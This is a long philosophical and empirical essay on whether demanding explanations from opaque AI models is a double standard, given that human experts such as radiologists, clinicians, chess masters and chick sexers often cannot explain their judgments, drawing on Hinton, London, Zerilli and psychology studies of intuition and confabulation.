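# Human experts and opaque models: whether demanding explanations from AI is a double standard

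## The argument and its premises

Many human experts make good judgments that they cannot fully explain. A radiologist can recognise a tumour on a scan, and a chess master can recognise a bad move, without being able to list everything that led to the judgment. Many machine-learning models share this trait. They learn from large sets of examples instead of following programmed rules, and often even their builders cannot say why a model produced a particular output. Doctors, philosophers and lawmakers have asked for explanations from such models before anyone relies on them. Critics reply with the parity argument, which holds that if people may rely on opaque experts because of their track records, they may also rely on opaque models that are equally reliable. On this view, demanding explanations only from models is a double standard, because it holds models to a stricter requirement than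 experts when there is no relevant difference between them.

### Hinton's surgeon

Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist whose research on neural networks underlies much of today's AI, posted a well-known version of the problem on Twitter in February 2020. A cancer patient has to choose between an AI surgeon that is a "black box" and cannot explain how it works but cures 90% of its patients, and a human surgeon who cures 80%. Hinton asked readers whether they wanted the AI surgeon to be illegal.

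Hinton had addressed the general question before, in December 2018, when an interviewer asked him about the role of AI in decisions during a G7 conference on AI in Montreal. In his answer, quoted in *Implementation of algorithms in pattern & impression evidence*, he said he was not an expert on social policy but did have expertise on whether regulators should insist that people can explain how their AI systems work. He thought they should not. In *A recipe to save lives*, a University of Toronto article about his appeal to physicians to embrace AI, he gives the example of reading a written number, which people and neural networks both do at once without being able to explain how.

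The surgeon case looks simple because it depends on several assumptions. One is that both cure rates are known and come from comparable patients. In real hospitals, a surgeon who accepts the hardest cases may have a lower rate for that reason. Another is that the average holds for the patient who is choosing. Suppose the AI cures 95% of patients with common tumours, who make up nine tenths of the total, and 45% of patients with rare ones. Its overall rate is still 90%, but a patient with a rare tumour would do far better with a human surgeon who cures 80% of both groups. A third assumption is that only the cure rate matters, so that the two surgeons' failures are equally bad and nobody minds who is accountable for them.

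Hinton asked whether the AI surgeon should be banned, and a patient who would personally choose the human surgeon can still think that others should have the choice. The surgeons' cure rates also differ by ten percentage points. Over a thousand patients, a ban would mean a hundred fewer cures, so the question is whether explanation is worth that difference. Someone can say no and still hold that explanation is worth two points, or that it should break a tie. The parity argument has to cover ties as well, so it needs a premise that Hinton's case leaves out, namely that the human surgeon offers no more explanation of the relevant kind than the machine does. Hinton described only the AI as unable to explain itself, and many readers probably picture a human surgeon who can.

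The value of an explanation also depends on the decision. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* describes the same trade-off in decisions to stop treatment that can no longer help, where a human doctor can give explanations but may predict the patient's course less accurately than an opaque model. Disputes over these decisions often arise because families do not learn what the doctors expect, or whether the real reason for stopping is futility or rationing. In such cases, a few points of accuracy may not be worth losing an explanation that the family can follow.

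### Opacity, track records and two standards

A judgment is opaque when the people who rely on it cannot know or follow the factors and steps that produced it. For neural networks, *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* adopts a distinction from Anders Søgaard. A network has training opacity when experts who inspect it cannot explain how its training data produced its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. It has inference opacity when they cannot explain why it predicts a certain output from a certain input. The parity argument mostly concerns inference opacity. A patient who asks why the radiologist suspects cancer wants to know about the current scan and has little interest in how the radiologist learned to read scans.

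A human judgment is opaque in a weak sense when the expert could explain the reasoning and a colleague could check it, but a layperson lacks the training to follow it. It is opaque in a strong sense when the expert can't explain the reasoning either. Both senses occur in the literature, and an argument that switches between them proves less than it seems to.

A track record measures how often a judge, human or machine, was right on cases whose answers became known. Developers typically train a model on cases with known answers, such as retinal photographs that doctors have labelled as showing diabetic eye disease or not. They then test it on a second set of labelled cases and count its right and wrong answers. The test usually produces two figures, the share of diseased eyes that the model flags (its sensitivity) and the share of healthy eyes that it clears (its specificity). In principle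 anyone can test a human doctor the same way.

A good record entitles people to believe different things depending on the standard they apply. On the reliabilist standard, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that is usually right, even if nobody knows how the process works. In medicine, for example, clinicians prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood its mechanism, and they have prescribed lithium as a mood stabiliser for half a century while the reason it works remains uncertain. *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025) takes these cases from the philosopher Alex John London and argues that if doctors may prescribe a drug without being able to explain how it works, it seems they may also rely on a generally reliable AI whose success they cannot explain.

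On the explanationist standard, justified reliance also requires an account of why the output is right. An essay for the Prindle Institute (2020) gives the example of a patient who receives a cancer diagnosis and asks the doctor for the reasons. A doctor who relied on a black box for the diagnosis has none to give. *Black-box assisted medical decisions* argues that physicians owe patients explanations of their diagnoses and treatment recommendations as part of a duty of care, and that a physician who simply follows an opaque model erodes that care, or at least trades some of it for the power of the AI.

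Explanationists have two worries, and a reply to one may not answer the other. The first is about truth. Without reasons, nobody can tell whether a particular output is correct. The second is about the patient's ability to choose, which *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* raises directly after the drug examples. Patients want to make their own choices about their health, or at least share in them, and they can fit a recommendation to their own values only if they can follow and evaluate the reasons for it. A better track record helps with the first worry but does little for a patient who would give up some chance of survival to keep her voice and wants to know whether the recommendation took that into account.

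### The premises

Set out in steps, the parity argument runs as follows.

1. Expert judgment is opaque.
2. The track record of expert judgment justifies relying on it.
3. A model can have an equal or better track record on the same task.
4. No other relevant difference exists between the expert and the model.

Therefore, relying on the opaque model is justified too.

Premise 1 is a claim about psychology, meant to rule out a rival explanation of why people are justified in trusting experts. If patients, or at least other doctors, could follow an expert's reasoning, that reasoning might be what justifies the trust, and an opaque model would have nothing equivalent. Reasoning can also be partly accessible, as when a radiologist can name only half of what she saw.

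Premise 2 combines the claim that relying on experts is justified, which few people deny, with the claim that their record is what justifies it, which is much more open to dispute. Patients seldom see their surgeon's figures. They may trust her because she trained for years, because a licensing board can revoke her license, or because colleagues would notice if she went wrong. If any of these is what justifies relying on her, a model does not gain the same justification by having an excellent record.

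Premise 3 is empirical, and its last four words matter because a model's record on a particular task with particular patients does not automatically carry over to a neighbouring task. The premise is also only that a model *can* match the expert, so the conclusion applies only to models that have done so, not to opaque models as a class.

Premise 4 is the hardest to establish because it denies that something exists, so a single good counterexample defeats it. Critics have offered several. People can question a human expert and hold her accountable. They also share most of her mental make-up, so they can often guess where she will make mistakes.

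Whether the argument needs premise 4 depends on how one reads premise 2. If premise 2 means that a good enough record justifies reliance on anything, the conclusion follows from premises 2 and 3 alone, and the human experts are only an illustration. A reliabilist can argue this way, but an explanationist will reject premise 2 on this reading. Premise 2 could instead mean only that a good record justifies reliance on experts, given everything else that is true of them. An explanationist can accept that, but the conclusion about models then follows only if none of those other facts matter, which is what premise 4 asserts. The charge of a double standard depends on this second reading, because the charge starts from the opponent's existing trust in people who cannot explain themselves.

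### The argument in print

London gave the argument its best-known medical form in 2019. In most of medicine, knowledge of causes is patchy, and successful practice often comes before the theory that explains it. London takes an example from Aristotle, in which a healer who knows from experience that chicken is good for the sick may do better than a theorist who knows that lean meat is healthy but not which meats are lean. His opponents, as he describes them, base their picture of expertise on fields like structural engineering, where experts know the causes at work and can use them to defend each choice.

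London uses aspirin and lithium as examples here, but they support less than premise 1. A doctor can have a clear reason for prescribing a drug whose mechanism is unknown, for instance that trials showed it to work. London then turns to the doctor's own judgment. Patients in the clinic often differ from patients in the trials, so clinicians adjust for age, sex or a second illness in ways that go beyond the tested evidence. It may be unclear what information they draw on, or whether an equally qualified colleague would decide the same way. London expresses premise 1 in terms that liken the clinician to the machine, writing that such judgment relies on an "associationist model" in the neural network in the clinician's head, and that others often have no access to it.

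He adds that plausible explanations have done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to smaller operations because of a theory that removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. They could explain their choice, but clinical trials eventually showed the theory to be false. The example counts against using explanations as a substitute for testing, but an explanationist who wants both can accept it.

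London calls a blanket preference for simpler models over more accurate ones a "lethal prejudice" unless there is concrete assurance that other benefits to patients offset the risk. People often omit this qualification when they repeat the phrase. Hatherley et al. (2025), in *Data over dialogue*, report the charge alongside opposing worries, including that opacity may conceal faulty inferences or biases and make it harder to say who is responsible when a patient is harmed. The charge does not depend on human minds being equally opaque. When a more accurate model would save lives, refusing to use it means that patients die, however well doctors can explain their decisions. But the charge applies only when the model has a better record than the alternative. When the records are equal, the argument rests entirely on the comparison with clinicians' own opacity.

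London also sets conditions for relying on opaque models. One neural network predicted deaths from pneumonia more accurately than its rivals but ranked patients with asthma as being at lower risk than the general population, because doctors routinely sent them straight to intensive care, where the extra care kept more of them alive. London argues that the ranking was correct as a forecast of who would die under standard practice, and that the mistake would be to use it to decide who needs intensive care, a task for which nobody had validated it. Many people instead take the case as proof that doctors must be able to see inside a model. London asks regulators to limit each system to the tasks on which it has proved accurate, to require trials against current care before deployment, and to have its accuracy checked again as clinical practice changes. This is a strong defence of premise 3's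 requirement that the task be the same. Still, people could spot the danger only because they knew about the asthma ranking, and a hospital that knew only the model's overall accuracy could have made the mistake London describes.

In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) make a version of the argument that also covers public decisions. They worry that people hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard, possibly because they overestimate how transparent human decision-makers can be. Their examples include loans, bail and parole, where hunches and first impressions shape many human decisions and people may come up with their stated reasons afterwards. They criticise a range of proposals that treat a system's inner workings as the ideal place to look for an explanation, including a 2018 report by a UK House of Lords committee.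 The committee found it unacceptable to deploy any AI system with a substantial impact on a person's life unless the system could give a "full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. It wanted regulators to be able to require more transparent systems in fields such as law, medicine and finance, even if that reduced accuracy. Zerilli and colleagues object that human decision-makers in those fields cannot meet such a standard.

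They think that people should have a right to an explanation of algorithmic decisions, so citing them in support of unexplained decisions is a misreading. They dispute only the form the explanation should take. They prefer one that gives reasons and the weight of different factors, as a person might, to one that describes the system's inner workings.

In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Scott Hill reduces the case against demanding more transparency from opaque AI to two premises. The first is that opaque AI decision-makers are at least as transparent as human ones. The second is that if they are, the concern that opaque AI should be more transparent is mistaken. Hill rejects the second premise, arguing that the hidden processes in people are more stable, uniform and safe than those in AI.

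As he restates it, this version differs from the four-step one in comparing amounts of transparency and leaving out track records. The conclusion is only that one particular complaint about AI fails, which is weaker than concluding that people may rely on the AI. A model could be as transparent as a judge and still be wrong half the time. The conditional premise also combines two ideas, which Hill gives as its motivation: people are content with human decision-makers despite their limited transparency, and what is good enough for humans is good enough for AI. The first corresponds roughly to premise 2 and the second to premise 4.

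Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, calls this family of views the "equal opacity argument" and counts the philosopher Cameron Buckner among its defenders, alongside Zerilli and colleagues. As Peters reports it, the argument is that people accept post hoc explanations from one another, which are given after a decision and may not describe what caused it, so they should also accept such explanations from AI systems. Peters disputes that the two cases are equal, because people who state their reasons often go on to regulate their conduct by them.

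Clinicians have a shorter version of the argument. According to *AI in Cardiac Imaging*, the human brain is itself a "black box", and medicine has been dealing with black-box decisions for millennia. The paper immediately adds the caveat that a patient can talk to a human decision-maker and probe the decision. This could be a relevant difference of the kind that premise 4 rules out.

Ross (2022) points out in *AI and the expert* that it also matters which humans AI is compared with. Most of the debate has compared AI with ordinary reasoners, whom people do expect to give explanations that make sense to others, at least when the stakes are high. Ross compares it with highly trained specialists. A patient could not fully follow a doctor's reasoning without something like a medical education, yet deferring to the doctor is reasonable and ethical. This comparison makes premise 1 almost undeniable,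 since the premise then needs only the weak sense of opacity, but it makes premise 4 harder to defend. Another cardiologist can examine a cardiologist's reasoning on the patient's behalf, whereas for some very complex models, as Ross notes, there may be no one who understands what each piece of data contributed to a prediction.

### Three conclusions that people run together

The parity argument set out above concludes that people may rely on opaque models. People often use the same name for arguments with two other conclusions. One is that humans and machines should meet the same standard, however strict it is. The other is that people should demand more of human experts than they do now.

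The principle of equal treatment, that like cases call for like demands, is not enough to decide among these. Suppose *s* is the amount of explanation that people demand before they rely on a judge, and *t* is the amount that the judge can supply. A judge passes when *t* is at least as great as *s*. Equal treatment requires the same *s* for the expert and the model, but it does not determine how high *s* should be. If the two are equally opaque, they have the same *t*, so both pass if *s* is low enough and both fail if it is higher. If the expert can supply more explanation than the model, the same *s* can admit the expert and exclude the model without a double standard.

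Zerilli and colleagues mostly defend a single standard for people and AI, which becomes stricter as a decision's potential effect on people grows. Who or what makes the decision is generally irrelevant. For parole decisions or medical screening, they would want some form of certification plus regular checks on performance, such as independent reviews and published reasons. For a system that recommends films or ranks web pages, certification may be enough. Both an opaque parole model and a human parole board could fail this test. They allow an exception if AI becomes far more accurate and less discriminatory than people, in which case stricter rules for AI would probably be justified to get the best performance from it.

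Some of the evidence Zerilli and colleagues present could support stricter demands on humans. Higher courts review trial judges' discretion only within narrow limits, and they remark that this could be seen as contrary to the principles of open justice. They use the point to defend machines, but a reader could equally use it to argue for closer review of judges' discretion, while leaving the demands on machines unchanged.

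Whether the argument supports relying on opaque models depends on premise 2. Someone who is sure that relying on opaque experts is justified, and who grants the other premises, has to accept the opaque model. Someone who is equally sure that nobody should rely on an unexplained model can grant premises 1, 3 and 4 but reject premise 2, concluding that a track record is not enough to justify relying on experts either. That position is consistent, and it avoids a double standard because it holds experts and models to the same requirement. But a hospital that adopted it would have to stop a radiologist with an excellent record from reporting a tumour she could see if she could not explain how she recognised it.

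## What radiologists, clinicians and chess masters cannot put into words

Premise 1 is that expert judgment is opaque. The usual examples are radiologists, clinicians and chess masters, and researchers have tested all three. Most of the tests concern first impressions, such as a sense that a scan looks wrong, which experts form before they have had time to reason. Patients usually rely on an expert's final judgment, which she may be able to explain even if she cannot explain her first impression.

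### Mammograms seen for half a second

Jeremy Wolfe, who studies visual attention at Harvard Medical School, told WBUR (2016) that radiologists often say, "Sometimes when the image comes up, I just know it's bad." Harold Kundel and Calvin Nodine had tested this ability in 1975 by showing ten radiologists normal and abnormal chest X-rays for a fifth of a second each, which left no time to search the film. According to *Spotting lesions in thorax X-rays at a glance*, a later study of the same skill, the radiologists noticed more than 70% of the abnormalities, compared with 97% when they had unlimited time. Kundel and Nodine proposed that reading an X-ray starts with a response to the whole image, which registers large departures from normal and guides the eyes to places that need checking.

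A figure like 70% means little by itself, since a reader who called every film abnormal would score 100%. Researchers therefore count false alarms as well and combine the two in a measure known as d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here H is the share of abnormal images the reader calls abnormal, F is the share of normal images she calls abnormal, and z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. A reader who guesses has a d′ of 0. A reader who flags 69% of the abnormal images and 31% of the normal ones has a d′ of 1, roughly what Kundel and Nodine's radiologists achieved.

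*A half second glimpse often lets radiologists identify breast cancer cases* (Evans, Haygood and colleagues, 2016) reports four experiments with 49 specialists in breast imaging. The radiologists saw each image for half a second and rated how abnormal it looked. In three of the experiments, they also clicked on an outline of the breast where an abnormality was most likely. The researchers chose subtle cancers. When both breasts belonged to the same woman, the average d′ was 1.14, which corresponds to about 72% correct. But the clicks landed on the abnormality only 21% of the time, compared with 18% for random clicks, a difference that could easily be chance. Radiologists who were more confident that a mammogram was abnormal were no better at locating the abnormality.

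An earlier experiment by the same group included 55 radiologists and 38 cytologists, who look for abnormal cells under a microscope. Both professions did better than chance after a quarter of a second, while people without medical training did not. The skill evidently comes from seeing many images, though learning it may not take years. In *Multiple expressions of “expert” abnormality gist in novices following perceptual learning*, 20 people with no medical background had brief training and learned to spot abnormal tissue samples at a glance better than chance.

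Evans and colleagues also tried to work out what the radiologists were responding to. Radiologists who saw a single breast did just as well, with a d′ of 1.16, so they didn't need to spot a mismatch between the two breasts. They still beat chance, with a d′ of 0.59, when the image showed the healthy breast of a woman with cancer in the other one. Small patches of tissue with no lesion also carried a weak signal. Removing the coarse features of the image made little difference, whereas removing the fine detail reduced d′ to 0.26. The radiologists therefore seem to have been picking up some property of the tissue's texture that extends well beyond the tumour and that none of them could have described in a report.

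Researchers may be able to describe the signal better than radiologists can. *Computer-extracted global radiomic features can predict the radiologists’ first impression* used software to measure features of whole mammograms and found that these could predict how abnormal an image would look to radiologists at first sight. This doesn't prove that the brain uses the same features, but it does mean that someone else can partly understand a judgment that is opaque to the person who makes it.

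Radiologists are much less accurate at a glance than when they read a mammogram normally. Experts who can study the image properly reach a d′ of about 2.5 to 3, or about 89% to 93% correct when half the images are abnormal. At a glance they make about three or four times as many mistakes. Real screening would be harder still, because only about 3 women in 1,000 have cancer. If radiologists were right about 72% of healthy women, they would recall about 280 healthy women per 1,000, whereas ordinary screening in North America recalls about 100 women altogether. First impressions are also unstable. In *Reliability of radiologists’ first impression when interpreting a screening mammogram*, 39 radiologists rated the same images on two occasions, seeing each for half a second, and only 13 met the minimum standard for consistency between their two sets of ratings.

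Much of radiologists' accuracy therefore comes from the stage they can talk about. Once a radiologist has found a lesion, she can point to it and describe its shape and edges, and a colleague can look at the same spot and disagree. She may still be unable to say why one shadow looks malignant and a similar one doesn't, and the glance experiments did not test whether she could.

The first impression may also affect the final report in ways the report leaves out. *Global processing provides malignancy evidence complementary to the information captured by humans* compared how 19 radiologists read 60 cases at a glance and in the usual way, and concluded that the glance provided evidence of cancer that detailed inspection had not captured. In *Radiologists can detect the ‘gist’ of breast cancer before any overt signs*, Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues (2018) gave 23 radiologists older mammograms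 from women who were found to have cancer only at a later screening. The radiologists could sense something abnormal even in images with no visible sign of cancer. More time may not help much with such images, since *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse* found that radiologists predicted risk about as well after half a second as when they could look for as long as they liked. This is the best evidence in radiology for opacity in the strong sense, because there is no lesion to point to, but the signal is weak and no radiologist would treat it as a diagnosis.

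### A doctor's gut feeling about a sick child

Family doctors see many children with infections, and nearly all of them recover without treatment. Occasionally a doctor feels that one of these children is seriously ill but cannot say why. *Clinicians' gut feeling about serious infections in children* (Van den Bruel, Thompson and colleagues, BMJ, 2012) analysed visits by 3,890 children in Flanders, Belgium. At the end of each visit, before test results arrived, the doctor recorded two judgments. The clinical impression was whether the child's history, appearance and examination pointed to a serious illness. The gut feeling was an intuitive sense that something was wrong, even if the doctor was unsure why. Hospital records later showed that 21 of the children had a serious infection, most often pneumonia.

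The gut feeling matters most when the clinical impression is reassuring, as it was for 3,369 of the children. Six of them had a serious infection after all. The doctors had a gut feeling about 46 of the 3,369, including two of the six. Van den Bruel and colleagues put the likelihood ratio at 25.5, meaning that a gut feeling multiplies the odds of serious infection by 25.5. To turn this into a probability:

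1. Doctors had a gut feeling about 2 of the 6 seriously ill children (33.3%) and 44 of the other 3,363 (1.31%). Dividing 33.3 by 1.31 gives about 25.5.
2. Before anyone considers the gut feeling, the odds of serious infection are 6 to 3,363, or about 0.0018.
3. Multiplying these odds by 25.5 gives about 0.0455.
4. A probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds, so the result is 0.0455 / 1.0455, or about 4.3%.

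The chance of serious infection therefore rose from about 1 in 560 to 1 in 23 (4.3%) when a clinician had a gut feeling. That is good reason to examine the child again, but the feeling was a false alarm 22 times out of 23. The estimate also depends on just two children. The study's margin of error for the likelihood ratio runs from 7.9 to 82, which puts the chance between about 1.4% and 13%.

Van den Bruel and colleagues then looked for signs associated with a gut feeling when the clinical impression was reassuring. One of the strongest was a parent's concern that this illness was different from earlier ones, which multiplied the odds of a gut feeling by about 36 in the fuller of their two analyses. A history of convulsions had an even larger estimated effect, but with a very wide margin of error. Doctors were also more likely to have the feeling when the child was drowsy, did not laugh,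 breathed differently or had lost weight. Coughs and diarrhoea made it less likely, and temperature made no difference.

These are ordinary signs, and the doctors had recorded them on a form. One five-year-old in the study was drowsy, vomiting and not laughing, with a temperature of 36.9°C. The doctor suspected a viral stomach infection and an upper respiratory infection, had a gut feeling that it was something worse, and did not refer the child at that visit. The child turned out to have a bacterial infection of the lymph vessels. The doctor could say what was wrong with the child's behaviour but perhaps not why it suggested something worse than the working diagnosis.

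The recorded signs accounted for only about a third of the variation in gut feelings. The rest may reflect some mix of unrecorded cues, differences between doctors and noise. Less experienced doctors reported the feeling more often, although theirs was about as good a guide as their seniors'. Van den Bruel and colleagues suggest that doctors gradually absorb what triggers the feeling into their conscious assessment. If that is right, doctors become somewhat better able to explain their judgements with practice, contrary to the popular picture of experts becoming more intuitive and less able to explain themselves. But the study compared different doctors at one time rather than following them through their careers.

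Later results suggest that the feeling adds less than the BMJ study found. *What gives rise to clinician gut feeling, its influence on management decisions* followed 8,394 children in England with a cough and respiratory infection. Clinicians were more likely to have a gut feeling when a child had signs such as shortness of breath, low energy, pallor or wheezing. After the researchers adjusted for other factors associated with the outcome, the feeling no longer predicted whether a child would come back sicker. In that study, at least, it seems the clinicians could have stated most of the useful information. *Value of parental concern and clinician's gut feeling* also found that clinicians' gut feelings, especially those of junior doctors, were of limited use for predicting serious bacterial infection.

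Quick judgments can also rest on ordinary evidence. In *Accuracy of 'My Gut Feeling'*, Cabrera, Thomas and colleagues (2015) had emergency physicians judge how sick patients were after seeing their main complaint and vital signs and watching them briefly. The physicians identified 73.9% of the sick patients and correctly judged 83.3% of the others not to be sick. A physician who quickly judged a patient sick because of very low blood pressure could easily have given that reason.

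An opaque judgment can even be part of a procedure that everyone can follow. Van den Bruel and Thompson describe a rule for ruling out serious infection in children. Serious infection is very unlikely if none of these is true: the doctor has a gut feeling, the child is short of breath, the child's temperature is above 39.5°C, or the child is between one and two and a half years old and has diarrhoea. The rule catches 97% of serious infections and correctly clears 87% of the other children. A parent could understand how the rule uses the gut feeling even if nobody knew what produced the feeling.

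### The moves that come to a chess master

Chess masters can explain more than either group of doctors, because much of their reasoning consists of calculated sequences of moves. A master might say, "If I take the knight, the queen has to recapture, and then the rook gives mate." Anyone who knows the rules can check this. She usually can't explain why she thought of taking the knight when there were thirty or forty other legal moves.

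In the 1930s and 1940s, Adriaan de Groot, a Dutch psychologist and strong chess player, studied how players choose a move by asking them to think aloud. His grandmasters started with better moves than weaker experts did, but did not look much further ahead. After seeing an unfamiliar position for a few seconds, they could also rebuild it almost perfectly from memory. William Chase and Herbert Simon (1973) repeated the memory test with a master, a good club player and a beginner. After seeing a position from a real game for five seconds, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the club player 8 and the beginner 4. The master lost this advantage when the pieces were arranged at random.

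Chase and Simon inferred that the master remembered more because she saw familiar groups of pieces where the beginner saw separate ones, not because she had a better memory in general. Recognising a group could also bring to mind the moves that usually work there. They tested only three players, but later researchers have confirmed the main result many times. Those researchers also found that masters keep a slight edge even on random boards. A master who learned tens of thousands of patterns by playing and studying games cannot list them, any more than most people can list the features by which they recognise their friends.

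Chess players can also be wrong about what they are doing while they think. The experiments that revealed this build on Abraham Luchins's work with water jugs. *Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones* (Bilalić and McLeod, 2014) describes how Luchins asked people in 1942 to measure out 100 units of water using jugs that held 21, 127 and 3 units. The solution is to fill the largest jug, then pour off 21 units once and 3 units twice. After several similar problems, people kept using this method even when a shorter one was available. When only the shorter one worked, many said the problem could not be solved, although people who had not practised the long method solved it quickly. Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect, after a German word for a mental set.

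Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Why good thoughts block better ones*, gave expert chess players a position with two ways to win and asked for the quickest. The more familiar was smothered mate, in which a knight checkmates a king trapped by its own pieces. It took five moves, and the other win took three. The players soon found the smothered mate and said they went on looking for something better, but eye tracking showed that they kept looking at the squares involved in the smothered mate. When the researchers changed the position so that smothered mate no longer worked, experts could find the shorter win, so it had not been too difficult for them.

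A later paper, *The mechanism of the einstellung (set) effect* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2010), describes the bias as unconscious because it continues while players believe they are looking for alternatives. The players' sincere descriptions of their own search were wrong, not just incomplete, which raises the wider question of how well anyone knows what guides their thinking.

The effect has limits. In *Inflexibility of Experts*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet estimated that a familiar solution could bring experts down to the level of players three standard deviations weaker, but they also found that the strongest players were less prone to the effect. In *The mechanisms and boundary conditions of the Einstellung effect in chess*, Sheridan and Reingold (2013) found that when the familiar move was a blunder, expert players avoided it and gradually turned their attention elsewhere, so players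 seem to get stuck mainly on familiar ideas that are good enough.

The smothered mate won the game no matter how the players found it, and they could prove that it won by showing the moves. A player can explain why a move is right without explaining how she thought of it. The proof may be all that the explanationist standard requires. But it would not show whether a better move existed, and no such proof is available in quiet positions where no line leads to a forced win. In those positions, a master may say that her opponent's pawns are weak or that her bishop is more active, and a weaker player may agree without being able to tell how much each point matters.

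### Nurses and chick sexers

An expert who says "I just knew" may be able to say more with help. Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter (1993) interviewed experienced nurses in neonatal intensive care, who could sometimes tell that a premature baby was developing an infection before laboratory tests confirmed it. The nurses tended to credit intuition or experience when people asked how they knew. Crandall and Getchell-Reiter instead used the critical decision method, in which the interviewer and the expert reconstruct a particular incident step by step. The interviewer then asks what the expert noticed at each point and what a less experienced colleague might have missed. Interviewed this way, the nurses described many specific cues, including some that the medical literature had not listed.

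*A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses Patient Assessment Skills* (Miletello, 1995) applied a similar approach to necrotizing enterocolitis, a bowel disease that kills 20% to 40% of the babies who get it. Its early signs are easy to mistake for those of an immature digestive system, and a cue that means little by itself can be a warning when it appears with others. This helps explain why nurses struggle to answer a general question about how they know a baby is sick. A nurse who names one cue at a time leaves out the combination, which may be what alarmed her.

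*The Critical Decision Method in Uncovering the Cognitive Work of Nursing* found eight nursing studies that had used the method, five of them about the cues nurses rely on. The resulting lists of cues are useful for training, but a nurse who reconstructs an incident months later may include cues that she did not notice at the time but has since learned are important. A good way to test a reported cue is to teach it to beginners and see whether they improve.

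Irving Biederman and Margaret Shiffrar studied chick sexing. Commercial hatcheries want to separate female chicks from males within hours of hatching, when the sexes look almost identical. Expert sexers sort about 1,000 chicks an hour with over 98% accuracy, looking at each for about half a second. Philosophers like the example because the sexers claim that in many cases they have no idea how they decide, as Horsey (2002) notes in *The art of chicken sexing*. Horsey compares them with chess players who "just see" the next move and with experts at medical diagnosis.

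For *Sexing Day-Old Chicks* (1987), Biederman and Shiffrar began by watching and interviewing Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks over 50 years. Biederman had studied a published set of pictures on and off for almost two decades without seeing what distinguished the sexes. The researchers asked Carlson to circle the important area in each picture, and he circled a bump about the size of a pinhead, rounded in males and flat or pointed in females. When they showed him a sketch of the difference, he agreed that it was the one that mattered.

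They then showed 18 of these pictures to 36 students and faculty members with no experience of the task, who got 60.5% right. Half then spent about a minute reading a sheet that explained where to look and what shape to look for, and their accuracy rose to 84%. People who took the test twice without instructions did slightly worse the second time. Five professional sexers averaged 72% on the same pictures. After reading the instructions, the beginners also tended to get the same pictures wrong as the professionals, and the correlation between the two groups rose from 0.21 to 0.82.

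In a minute, the beginners had learned only part of a chick sexer's job. The pictures came from articles about rare and difficult types, and a flat photograph lacks information that a sexer gets by pressing on a live chick. Sexers also have to learn to handle the birds. The professionals said it took them about two and a half months to reach 95% accuracy and several years to learn all the rare types. Biederman and Shiffrar think the simple rule does not cover some of these types. Even so, much of a skill that had seemed impossible to describe could be written on one sheet of paper. Some sexers already called the males "round" and the females "pointy", but none remembered seeing a simple diagram during training. They had learned by sorting live chicks while an expert checked their answers.

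### Which parts are opaque, and to whom

The experts in these studies lack different kinds of knowledge about their judgments. A radiologist who glimpses a mammogram for half a second does not know what she responded to. A doctor with a gut feeling may know the signs behind it but not how much weight each had. A chess master can show that a move wins but can't say what brought it to mind, and may be mistaken about whether she looked for other moves. Only the radiologist gives no factors at all for her judgment, and with more time she can usually give some.

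How opaque an expert's reasoning is also depends on who is asking. Most of a specialist's reasoning is opaque to her patients, if only in the weak sense. Researchers can sometimes explain more than the specialist herself, because they can compare hundreds of judgments and change one feature of an image at a time. But their findings are general. Doctors tend to worry more when a parent says an illness is different, but a parent can't tell from that whether her own remark was what worried her child's doctor.

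In medicine, the judgments that are hardest to explain are mostly treated as reasons to investigate further. Evans and colleagues say that nobody would suggest basing a diagnosis on a first glimpse, and Van den Bruel and colleagues want a gut feeling to lead to a full examination, advice from a more experienced clinician, and guidance to the parents about what to watch for. The parity argument can fairly compare these judgments with an opaque model that marks scans for a second look. The comparison is weaker for a model that replaces the radiologist's full reading and gives only a probability of cancer, because a radiologist doing the same work can normally say where the suspected cancer is.

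The chick sexers come closest to what premise 1 describes, since they make a final decision in half a second, are almost always right, and often say they don't know how they do it. But when unsure about a bird, they could ask another sexer to look, and if the two disagreed, they cut the bird open.

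## Whether the reasons people give match what moved them

Experts give reasons when asked. A family doctor who decides against prescribing a drug will usually say why, and so will a bank official who refuses a loan. If these reasons accurately report what moved the expert, people can find out much of what produced a judgment by asking. Premise 1, that expert judgment is opaque, therefore depends on the further claim that the reasons are unreliable reports.

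A person can give a good reason for a decision that isn't the reason they made it. Suppose a doctor withholds a drug because the patient irritated her, but says she did it because his cholesterol was only slightly raised. The cholesterol level may be a sound reason to withhold the drug, and another doctor can check it. But someone who wants to predict how she will treat the next patient with the same cholesterol needs to know about the irritation. If she believes her own false account of her reasons, psychologists call it confabulation.

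### Nylon stockings and job applicants

In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments. In their best-known experiment, presented as a consumer survey, 52 passers-by said which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality and then explained their choice. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked directly whether it could have had an effect, almost everyone denied it.

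Nisbett and Wilson thought that people explain a choice by asking themselves what would plausibly lead someone to make it, not by remembering how they made it. The quality of the knit is a more plausible reason for liking stockings than their place on a table. If that is right, a stranger who knows only the outline of the situation should explain the choice as well as the person who made it.

Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by giving women a long file about someone applying to be a counsellor at a crisis centre. They varied five details, including whether the applicant was attractive, whether she had an excellent academic record and whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The women rated her on four qualities and said how much each detail had influenced each rating. Because different women received different files, the researchers could calculate the actual average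 effect of each detail.

For ratings of how intelligent the applicant was, the correlation between the reported and real effects was 0.94, where 1 means the two rise and fall exactly together and 0 means they are unrelated. For ratings of how likeable, sympathetic and flexible she was, it was −0.31, 0.14 and 0.11, so the readers' reports on these were practically worthless. Other people, who had seen no file and had only a short description of each detail, were about as accurate as the readers, both on intelligence and on the other traits.

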